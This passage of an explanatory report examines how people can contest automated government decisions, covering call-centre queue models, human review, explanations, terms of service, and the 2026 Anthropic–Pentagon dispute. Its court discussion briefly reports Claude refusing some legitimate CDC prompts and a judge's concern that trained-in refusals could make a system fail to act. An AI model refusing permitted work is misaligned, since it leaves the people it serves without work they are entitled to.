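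Winning the case did not quickly shorten the queue. A year later, Harpool found "no significant improvement" in how Missouri ran the program. KCUR (2025) reported that the phone system automatically ended more than 50,000 calls to the interview line in March 2025.

### Why the queue kept growing

People who need money for food call back after hanging up, so today's abandoned calls add to tomorrow's queue. Call centers often choose staffing levels with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers wait for a while and then hang up for good, shortening the queue. Daw and colleagues built a model that includes the repeat calls.

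In the model, some people who hang up try again within hours, others try again after several days, and the rest never call again. The model counts those who never call again as denials. Some callers reach an agent but have to call back later, for instance because they need another document. Successful applicants return about six months later to renew their benefits.

When the call center is overloaded, the number of people it loses each day settles at a simple difference:

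people who give up = new callers − (successful calls × share of recipients who leave the program without renewing)

Suppose agents complete 900 calls a day, and half of all recipients eventually call back to renew. Renewals then take up 450 of the 900 calls, leaving 450 for new applicants. If 600 new applicants start calling each day, 150 of them will eventually give up. If callers were more persistent, they would wait longer, but just as many would eventually give up because agents would still complete only 900 calls a day. If renewals came due less often and took up only 300 calls, agents could serve all 600 new applicants.

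Daw and colleagues fitted the model to records from four Missouri call centers that the state had disclosed in the lawsuit. They then calculated how many staff each center would need to bring the average wait below one minute.

| Call center | Calls a day | Actual staff | Staff needed, Erlang-A | Staff needed, with repeat calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 32.5 | 13 | 52 |
| 2 | 2,932 | 52 | 125 | 194 |
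| 3 | 2,397 | 72 | 203 | 217 |
| 4 | 712 | 51 | 58 | 58 |

At the second center, for example, callers waited almost two hours on average to reach an agent, and the model estimates that only about a fifth of daily calls came from new applicants. A manager who relied on Erlang-A would hire 69 fewer people than needed.

The first center has the largest percentage gap, but it is weak evidence. Its staff had about 290 hours available each day for about 79 hours of work, so it does not fit a model that assumes overload. The call volumes in the paper's text also don't match those in its table, and the records did not track who called back. The general point about repeat calls is better supported than the exact staffing numbers.

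The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. Using the second center, Daw and colleagues found that the state could get the same improvement with no new staff by making each call 75 percent shorter or by letting people renew once a year. With 50 extra staff, halving call length would be enough. A 75 percent cut would shrink a 22-minute call to five and a half minutes, which might cause mistakes about eligibility. Less frequent renewals may require a change in federal policy.

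Daw and colleagues call this kind of failure "emergent arbitrariness" because it comes from the whole system rather than one bad rule. They contrast it with *Barry v. Lyon*, an earlier case in which a state's automated matching had added an eligibility requirement absent from federal law. That state could fix the problem by removing the match, but Missouri had no equivalent code to remove.

### Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

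A human reviewer could correct mistakes before anyone needs to appeal, and European law treats a decision differently if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the role the policies give them. He also argued that these policies make faulty software look acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

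Experimental evidence on how people respond to software is more mixed. In 2021 Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about government loans or pretrial release. Seeing a risk score made the loan participants more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. So a score can change how a reviewer weighs a case even if she doesn't copy it.

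Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested deference to algorithms in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert, although trusting the two equally is a mistake if the algorithm is less accurate. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The third experiment, conducted with civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find that pattern. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Reviewers may therefore do better when they know what kind of error to look for.

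Some staff trust software too little. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Connecticut program that prepared benefit renewals for caseworkers. Average decision time rose after the state introduced it. Officials thought caseworkers were repeating the program's work because poor training had left them suspicious of it.

Nevada planned to use privately owned software in the appeals themselves. It gave Google a $1 million contract for a tool that reads the transcript and evidence from an unemployment appeal and recommends a decision. The tool reportedly cuts the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials told reporters that a human referee reviews every case and looks into any recommendation she disagrees with. This procedure catches errors that the referee notices, but nothing prompts a second look if she accepts a wrong recommendation.

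### Explanations that help people reapply

A person who appeals needs to find the error. Computer scientists often propose a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "you would have been accepted if your income had been $5,000 higher." It is easy to produce and understand, and it doesn't require the vendor to reveal its code.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates two uses for explanations of automated decisions: recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, and contestability, which gives someone grounds to demand that an institution revoke a decision it has already made. To support a challenge, an explanation need not prove that the decision was wrong, but it must show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review.

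Suppose the agency tells Nora Lind, the invented claimant who lost her benefit because of a fraud score of 91, that she would have scored below the threshold if she had held one job for the past year. That may be true, and it might help her plan, but it treats the score as correct. She would also have passed without the second address that the software wrongly linked to her, and that explanation would give her grounds to appeal. The agency could send her only the first explanation and honestly claim to have explained the decision.

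Many different explanations of one decision can be true at once, which Huang and Grote call the "Rashomon problem." Explanations usually give the smallest change that would reverse the result, but a person appealing needs the change that exposes a mistake, which the agency may prefer not to show. Discrimination is even harder to find, because a model may treat someone differently only for a combination of traits. The number of tests needed to check every combination rises from three for two traits to 1,023 for ten.

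People may need expert knowledge to use even the right explanation. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rates a man as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The model has learned that vegan diets often lack iron, but he has a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. He can challenge the prediction only if he understands both facts.

Huang and Grote argue that showing people their records is a better way to find simple data errors, because the person can correct the record and the institution can run the decision again. For other errors, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, which a caseworker would help them choose. This costs money and creates some risk that people will learn to manipulate the model or extract private data from it. Huang and Grote also assume a fully automated decision, but an official signed Nora's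 letter, so she would also need to know how that official had used the score.

### A right to test the software

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* proposes a legal right to query the model. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to use a test version of the system. She would have up to 50 attempts to change some of her details and see whether the result changed. The organization would have to use the same version of the model that made the original decision. She would see scores but not the code, so a vendor could keep its trade secrets.

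In Stewart's example, a hiring program rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, above the passing mark of 0.60. The employer now has to justify the difference, although she has not proved age discrimination. For fraud detection, where unrestricted access could help criminals, Stewart would let a licensed representative run the tests, so Nora would probably have to use one.

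To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. That single success came in California, where public anger and pressure from legislators reversed mass lockouts from unemployment accounts.

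These figures don't show that access helps challengers win. Lawyers tend to reject cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Stewart acknowledges both problems. The coding creates a third, because Stewart counted challengers in borderline cases as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. This made a well-prepared case more likely to count as one with access. A single researcher did all the coding. Another table in the paper gives 1 success in 13 cases without access, instead of 1 in 11.

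The argument for the right doesn't depend on those success rates, because people without access can lose before anyone considers whether the decision was wrong. But a company could program the test version to behave better than the one in use, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run surprise checks, which would require staff who can test the software.

### Checking decisions without waiting for appeals

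Missouri's applicants could not have found the fault in the queue by testing a model. Ho and colleagues propose that agencies continually measure the quality of their decisions, even when no one complains. They build on the work of the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 that appeals expose only a small fraction of a benefits agency's errors, and that fairness depends on how the agency manages its work.

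The hypothetical agency could draw 400 of its 100,000 decisions at random and have experts decide them again. They would find about 40 errors, enough to estimate that between 7 and 13 percent of all decisions are wrong. If 20 of the 40 had the same cause, correcting it would prevent about 5,000 errors a year, compared with the 300 that appeals fixed.

Evaluation can also catch errors that nobody would appeal. Wisconsin used a Google model to help clear a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims. The model could approve a claim or leave it for an employee, but could not deny one, so anyone wrongly approved had no reason to complain. State auditors reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent, although a state official said the model had made "no mistakes." The agency had tested the model before using it but rejected the auditors' call for continued testing. It is unclear whether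 employees would have done better, because the federal error rate of 29 to 33 percent for these decisions also counts faults such as poor explanations.

Ho and colleagues point to the IRS as evidence that such checks are practical. In 1978 Congress asked its auditors to test the agency's telephone help line, and they found that staff answered 96 percent of calls and gave correct answers to 87 percent of questions. The IRS later set up its own system of test calls and reported 90.4 percent accuracy in 2023. State unemployment agencies have no comparable system. When independent researchers called government offices in 2021, fewer than 40 percent of their calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

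The errors an agency finds depend on what it measures. Daw and colleagues note that federal reviewers check samples of SNAP cases mainly for payment errors. These checks can miss applicants who never got through the application process. By a separate federal measure, states handled nearly half of SNAP denials improperly or without adequate notice in 2023. Not all of those people were eligible, because a state can correctly refuse someone and still send an inadequate notice.

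Ho and colleagues argue that due process already requires evaluation, because the *Mathews* test has courts weigh the risk of error, and an agency can't state that risk if it has never measured its error rate. Courts have not yet adopted this reading as a general rule. In the federal lawsuit over Michigan's MiDAS software, the judges refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, which left four people with claims. The appeals court then focused on the notices those four had received, not on how the state should have designed or tested the software.

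### What a sample cannot hear

Nora's file has a 1 in 250 chance of being among the 400 that experts review. If it isn't, nobody has listened to her, and she can't tell from a report that the agency is right 90 percent of the time whether it was right about her. Stewart similarly argues that someone refused a home can't overturn the refusal by citing an audit's finding of an average difference between groups. Huang and Grote object that replacing individual explanations with checks on the whole system leaves people with no part in correcting decisions about themselves.

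Ho and colleagues accept that due process involves dignity and trust as well as accuracy, and they want agencies to measure more than error rates. But measuring whether people feel fairly treated does not give them a chance to speak. The agency also chooses the sample and the experts, and it may be slow to publish bad results.

Appeals and sample checks catch different mistakes. If the sample shows that the software often attaches old addresses to the wrong people, the agency can search for every case with that fault and reopen Nora's without waiting for her appeal. If her second address came from one clerk's typing error, the sample will almost certainly miss it, and she will need an official who can listen to her and change the decision.

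## How do a company's terms of service differ from law?

Nora Lind can appeal to the agency that stopped her benefit. But the second address that raised her fraud score is stored in a vendor's software, and if she writes to the vendor, it can reply that its agreement is with the agency. Data protection law may let her demand a correction from the agency, but the vendor's terms normally give her no rights because she was never asked to agree to them.

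| | Law | A company's terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | Legislators, or officials acting under a statute | The company, sometimes after negotiating with a large customer |
| Who can change it? | The legislature by a public vote, or an agency, usually after inviting comments | Usually the company alone, with short notice or none |
| Must the decider give reasons? | Usually, for a determination | Only if the contract or a statute requires it |
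| Who hears disputes? | An appeals office or tribunal, then a court | The company's support staff, then an arbitrator or a court that the company has chosen |
| What can the winner get? | A new decision, restored payments or an end to the unlawful rule | Often a small sum that the contract caps |
| Must like cases get like treatment? | Yes, unless the agency can justify the difference | Not in general, though discrimination law still applies |
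| Does the affected person have rights? | Yes, against a determination | The customer does, but the person the customer uses the product on usually doesn't |

The middle column describes what people are entitled to by law. Robodebt's recipients often did not get it, but they could still go to court, as Deanna Amato did. The last row matters most for government software, because an agency can negotiate better terms for itself on every other point without helping Nora.

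### The person outside the contract

A contract normally gives rights only to those who made it. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers is an agreement between Anthropic and the agency that places the order. If Nora's agency had bought the model behind her score on these terms, Anthropic could update its usage policy by email, but the new version would normally not apply until the agency's next order. The agency could negotiate if it considered the change material. Both parties would have to sign most other amendments. The agency could also pursue disputes under a federal statute on government contracts.

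Nora would get no email and could not start a dispute. The contract leaves the agency to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose, and Anthropic does not promise that the output is accurate. If Nora filed a public records request, the agency would have to notify Anthropic before releasing any of the company's confidential information, so that Anthropic could argue for withholding it.

American courts rarely let outsiders enforce government contracts, even when the contracts exist to help them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that capped the prices they charged certain hospitals and clinics. The county, which ran some of these facilities, sued over alleged overcharging. The Supreme Court ruled against it without dissent, reasoning that the agreements only repeated duties in a statute that Congress had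 left to the government to enforce. Nora's claim would be weaker than the county's because the software contract contains no promise to her.

Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce a contract term if the contract expressly gives them that right, or if the term is meant to benefit them and the parties haven't ruled this out. A benefits agency could therefore require its vendor to answer claimants' questions about their data, and let claimants enforce that duty. The vendor would probably charge more.

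Without such a clause, even a rule meant to protect someone does little to help them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of ChatGPT, forbid them to use its answers for important decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. A caseworker who pastes Nora's file into a personal account and follows the answer breaks this rule. OpenAI can close the account, but the terms don't require anyone to tell Nora or reconsider her case.

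### Clauses in AI companies' terms

The widest survey of these terms is Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), which covers 86 products. They combined a list of the 50 most visited generative AI sites with a law firm's list of products its clients were following, then removed products that did not fit the study. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two assistants read each set.

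| What the terms do | Share of 86 products |
|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties | 98% |
| Let one side change the terms without the other's consent | 97% |
| Rule out some types of damages | 97% |
| Try to block negligence claims | 85% |
| Cap or fix the damages | 84% |
| Choose where disputes take place | 81% |
| Require arbitration | 55% |
| Ban class actions | 51% |

In 76 of the 86, the terms expressly gave the company, and not the user, the power to change them. In 47, the company could do so without meaningful notice, for instance by altering only the "last revised" date on its website. Most US courts enforce such clauses, though some judges have refused to.

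The terms of about half of these products prohibit users from bringing group lawsuits, which changed the rules in Michigan, Houston and Idaho. Arbitration also moves disputes from a public court to a private decision-maker, and the terms of 13 products require secrecy. Still, Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses less often than an earlier survey of online contracts in other industries, which found them 66 percent of the time. Some of the terms were carelessly drafted. For example, one chatbot company's terms refer disputes to the courts of a nonexistent "Netherlands County," California.

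The study left out cloud infrastructure and products whose makers rely heavily on private contracts, such as IBM Watson, so it describes the terms that individuals and small organizations accept. A large agency may get better terms. An agency that buys without negotiating should expect terms close to those in the table.

An earlier comparison, *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025), covered 13 services in early 2023. It found that almost all the companies gave users ownership of what the software produced, along with the risk that it infringed someone's copyright. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned anyone who knowingly infringed and cost it money that "we're going to come find you." Edwards and colleagues concluded that AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social media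 platforms had done.

The later study found much the same division of risk. The terms for 75 of the 86 products required users to cover certain claims against the company, while the terms for only two offered users similar cover for copyright claims over the output. A vendor that makes its customer responsible for output has less reason to find errors itself.

### Two companies' current terms

OpenAI promises individual users "at least 30 days advance notice" of changes to its terms that materially harm them. Other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a broader clause: "We may revise and update these Terms at our discretion." Users agree to new terms by continuing to use the service after Anthropic posts them.

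OpenAI sends most disputes to a private arbitrator, although users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account and can take small claims to court. Anthropic lets users sue, but only in San Francisco. Both companies cap what a user can recover at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is more. OpenAI counts payments from the last 12 months and Anthropic from the last six, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, unless the law overrides the cap.

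OpenAI and Anthropic can each suspend a user the company believes has broken its rules, and Anthropic can do so without notice. Neither company's terms promise reasons, and both mention an appeal that the company itself hears. According to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (2023), OpenAI added its appeal in a November 2023 revision of its terms, which also banned the use of output for important decisions about people. OpenAI could remove either provision by revising its terms again, with 30 days' notice if the change materially harmed users.

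OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override a business customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict, so a purchasing official needs to read both. US federal purchasing rules give agencies some protection by requiring their consent to material changes.

A company's terms can also differ between customers. Anthropic has separate terms for consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. In the European Economic Area, though not in Switzerland, EU law makes unfair terms in consumer contracts unenforceable. ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors company policies, notes that Anthropic may agree to different use restrictions with government customers, and that the public cannot see the differences. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that such restrictions can matter a great deal. A person whose file an agency runs through an Anthropic model can't tell from the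 published policy which restrictions apply.

### When the Constitution binds a company

Under the US state action doctrine, constitutional rights bind the government, and bind private parties only when they act as government. Harbor Remittance therefore could not demand a due process hearing from its bank.

The leading recent case, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), shows how hard it is to bring a private body within the doctrine. New York State required cable companies to reserve channels for programs made by the public, and New York City chose a private nonprofit to run the channels in Manhattan. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film criticizing the nonprofit, which aired it and later suspended them. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit.

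Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private body can count as government if it performs a function that only government has traditionally performed, if government compels it to act, or if government acts jointly with it. Very few activities meet the first test. Running an election does, but running a public access channel did not, because private operators had done that too. A government contract isn't enough by itself. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city had appointed the nonprofit to run a public forum on its behalf, so the nonprofit should have been bound by the city's constitutional duties.

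*AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) argued that courts should apply these tests to vendors whose AI systems directly influence government decisions. The paper responded to lawsuits in which states said they could not explain or repair software they had bought. It summarizes the states' general position as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand." The vendor might understand the software, but it could reply that it was not bound by the Constitution.

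Older Supreme Court cases could support either Nora or the vendor. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor treated prisoners under a contract with North Carolina. The Court held that he acted for the state because it had a constitutional duty to provide medical care and had given him that job. Nora could argue that the vendor similarly does part of the agency's work when it decides who looks like a fraud. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), however, private nursing homes decided to move Medicaid patients to cheaper care. The state paid for and regulated the homes and adjusted patients' benefits after the moves, but the Court held that the state was not responsible for decisions that rested on private medical judgment. The vendor could argue that its engineers likewise made a private technical judgment when they decided how much weight to give a second address.

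I expect *Blum* to protect a vendor less when the agency commissioned the score in order to end benefits, because the vendor and the agency are then working toward the same decision.

It is less clear how much a claim against the vendor would add, since the agency already has to obey the Constitution. Houston's teachers sued their school district, not SAS. The main gain would be damages, which people generally can't win from a state under the main federal civil rights statute but could seek from a company that had acted for the state. The company would also have to produce evidence as a defendant. People harmed by a federal agency's vendor would gain less, because in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Court refused to allow such damages claims against a company that ran a halfway house for federal prisoners. Vendors would probably raise their prices to cover the risk. Courts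 have not adopted Crawford and Schultz's proposal as a general rule.

### Legal duties for private rules

A legislature can also leave a company's rules in place but give people legal rights when the company applies those rules. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, does this for social media. Platforms still write their own content rules, but they must apply them objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.

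A platform that removes a post must tell the user why it did so, which rule it applied, and whether software made the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the user can still go to court. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and outside dispute rules.

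The European Commission has reported that users challenged about 165 million platform decisions through internal complaints in roughly the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30 percent. Far fewer disputes go outside the company. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

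One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reported a higher rate for its first months, with users winning more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. Many of those wins were by default, because the platform had not supplied the disputed post. As with other appeals, none of these rates shows how often platforms are wrong overall. But 50 million reversals suggest that a duty to hear complaints changes many results, even if platforms would have reversed some of those decisions anyway.

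Edwards and colleagues thought it unlikely that the Act covers generative AI models. Extending it to these models would help someone whose chatbot account had been closed, but not Nora, who has no account with the vendor. A similar law for government software would have to give rights to everyone affected by a decision, even if they aren't the vendor's customers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an outside appeal body, the Oversight Board, before the EU required one. The board began accepting cases in October 2020 and issued its first decisions in January 2021. Meta funds it through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. Meta has promised to follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's recommendations about the company's rules.

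The Oversight Board can hold Meta to the company's own rules. In May 2021 it upheld Meta's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected to the suspension being indefinite because Meta's rules included no such penalty. Meta then limited the suspension to two years. A court reviewing a public agency's decision might have raised the same objection.

Few users get a decision from Meta's Oversight Board, because the board chooses its cases. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in most of these cases, which is unsurprising because it looks for difficult or important ones. The EU's dispute bodies can't choose their cases like this, but platforms don't have to follow their decisions.

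Meta also kept the power to change its rules. In January 2025 it relaxed its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States. The board later criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but could not reverse them.

### When customers can leave

Companies have good reasons to write some rules themselves. If criminals discover how to make a chatbot write convincing bank fraud emails, the company can prohibit the method and block it within a day, while a legislature might need a year. The company's engineers also know more about the product than most legislators do. Private rules can be stricter than the law, as OpenAI's ban on important decisions about people often is. Customers who dislike the rules can also leave, while escaping a statute may mean moving to another country.

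Leaving a service works best when it is easy and a competitor offers better terms. A ChatGPT subscriber who objects to arbitration can cancel and switch to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whose terms provide for disputes to be settled in court. Someone who objects to a company changing its terms without users' agreement has fewer options, because the terms of 83 of the 86 products in Newman and Sawicki's study allow this. Most people never compare terms. In an earlier study that Newman and Sawicki cite, only 0.2 percent of internet users opened the fine print.

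An agency finds it harder to leave. It has to pay for a new system, as Michigan did, and also move its records and retrain its staff. Nora can leave only by giving up her benefit, and Harbor only by closing its business.

People affected by the software's decisions depend on the agency to change vendors for them, but the agency may not notice the errors that hurt them, or may even gain from those errors. If the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people a benefit of $300 a month, the agency spends $3.6 million less each year. Unless those people appeal or somebody audits the refusals, the agency will record a saving and have little reason to look for another vendor.

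## Who decides when a company's terms conflict with a government's orders?

Some agencies want to leave a vendor whose terms forbid something they want to do. In early 2026 this happened to the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The department could have just bought from someone else, but it also declared Anthropic a risk to national security and barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

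### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The chronology in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is largely undisputed. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose a target and fire by itself. These limits did not seem to worry the department. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

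That fall, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

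The dispute worsened when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and defense officials took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

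Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense requires. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that national defense requires it.

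Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing that the company wanted the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." About an hour later Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The same day, the company received two formal designations, under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713.

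### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The extracts OpenAI published tied these limits closely to existing rules. For instance, its models could not independently direct a weapon where law or department policy required human control, so a change of policy could have weakened the limit. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud and keep its own safety filters on them. Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

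After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording to their contract in early March that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. That is more specific than a promise to obey the law. But OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether another clause qualifies the new wording.

OpenAI's general usage policies don't resolve that question either. The October 2025 version prohibits national security and intelligence uses unless OpenAI reviews and approves them, but it doesn't specify what a particular agency has permission to do.

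### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress wrote both statutes to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but defined the danger differently in each. Section 3252 grew out of a 2010 concern about attacks on military networks and covers systems used for national security. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too.

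| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do? | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Which court ruled? | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
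| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic get due process? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic was not a saboteur and did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She also found that the department had broken its own procedures, and that the record contained no explanation of which less drastic measures Hegseth had considered. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. Lin contrasted the memo's warnings with officials' actions at the time, such as continuing to negotiate. In April the government was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity.

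Lin accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, writing that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." But she found the penalties that went beyond choosing another vendor were unlawful, including the order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The case under Section 4713, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went straight to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

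The central question was what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that the word should be read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously," and so covers only hostile acts. Katsas reasoned that "manipulate" doesn't have to imply a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions," RedState reported, but held that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. He thought the California ruling was compatible with his own, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility more clearly than "any person" and "manipulate" do.

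The two courts also described Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the department had it. Katsas emphasized that Anthropic builds some restrictions into its models, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." In one known case in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

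The descriptions are easier to reconcile if we separate the current model from later versions. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The remaining worry was that Anthropic might train a limit into a later version without the department noticing. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so a defense system might "fail to engage" when needed.

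The seriousness of this worry depends on testing. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one military task in 200. If the department tests it on 100 tasks chosen at random, it has a 61 percent chance of seeing no refusals. If it tests 1,000, the chance falls below 1 percent. More tests would help less if Claude refused only in rare situations that the testers hadn't imagined. But any vendor's model could contain such a fault, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

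The majority also accepted Hegseth's claim that no less drastic measure would work. According to National Law Review, it reasoned that the department could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. Katsas and Rao were skeptical of Anthropic's complaint that the designation had damaged its reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. They added that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging.

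### Whether the government punished Anthropic's speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government had harmed it, and that the speech was the reason. The D.C. Circuit agreed on the first two points but rejected the third. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the judges' timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had responded by giving it more work. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on military AI, and they acted only when he refused the clause.

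Michael's memo supports both courts' views. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic "insisted on terms of service" stricter than the law, which sounds like a contract dispute. He also wrote that it rose when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press," which is a complaint about speech. Lin gave more weight to that complaint and to Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance." The D.C. Circuit thought such rhetoric was seldom a good basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully.

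The judges were also reviewing different actions. Lin was considering a designation, but also Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. A refusal to sign a military contract can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it does much less to explain why a housing regulator had to stop or why a contractor could not use Claude for its own accounts.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

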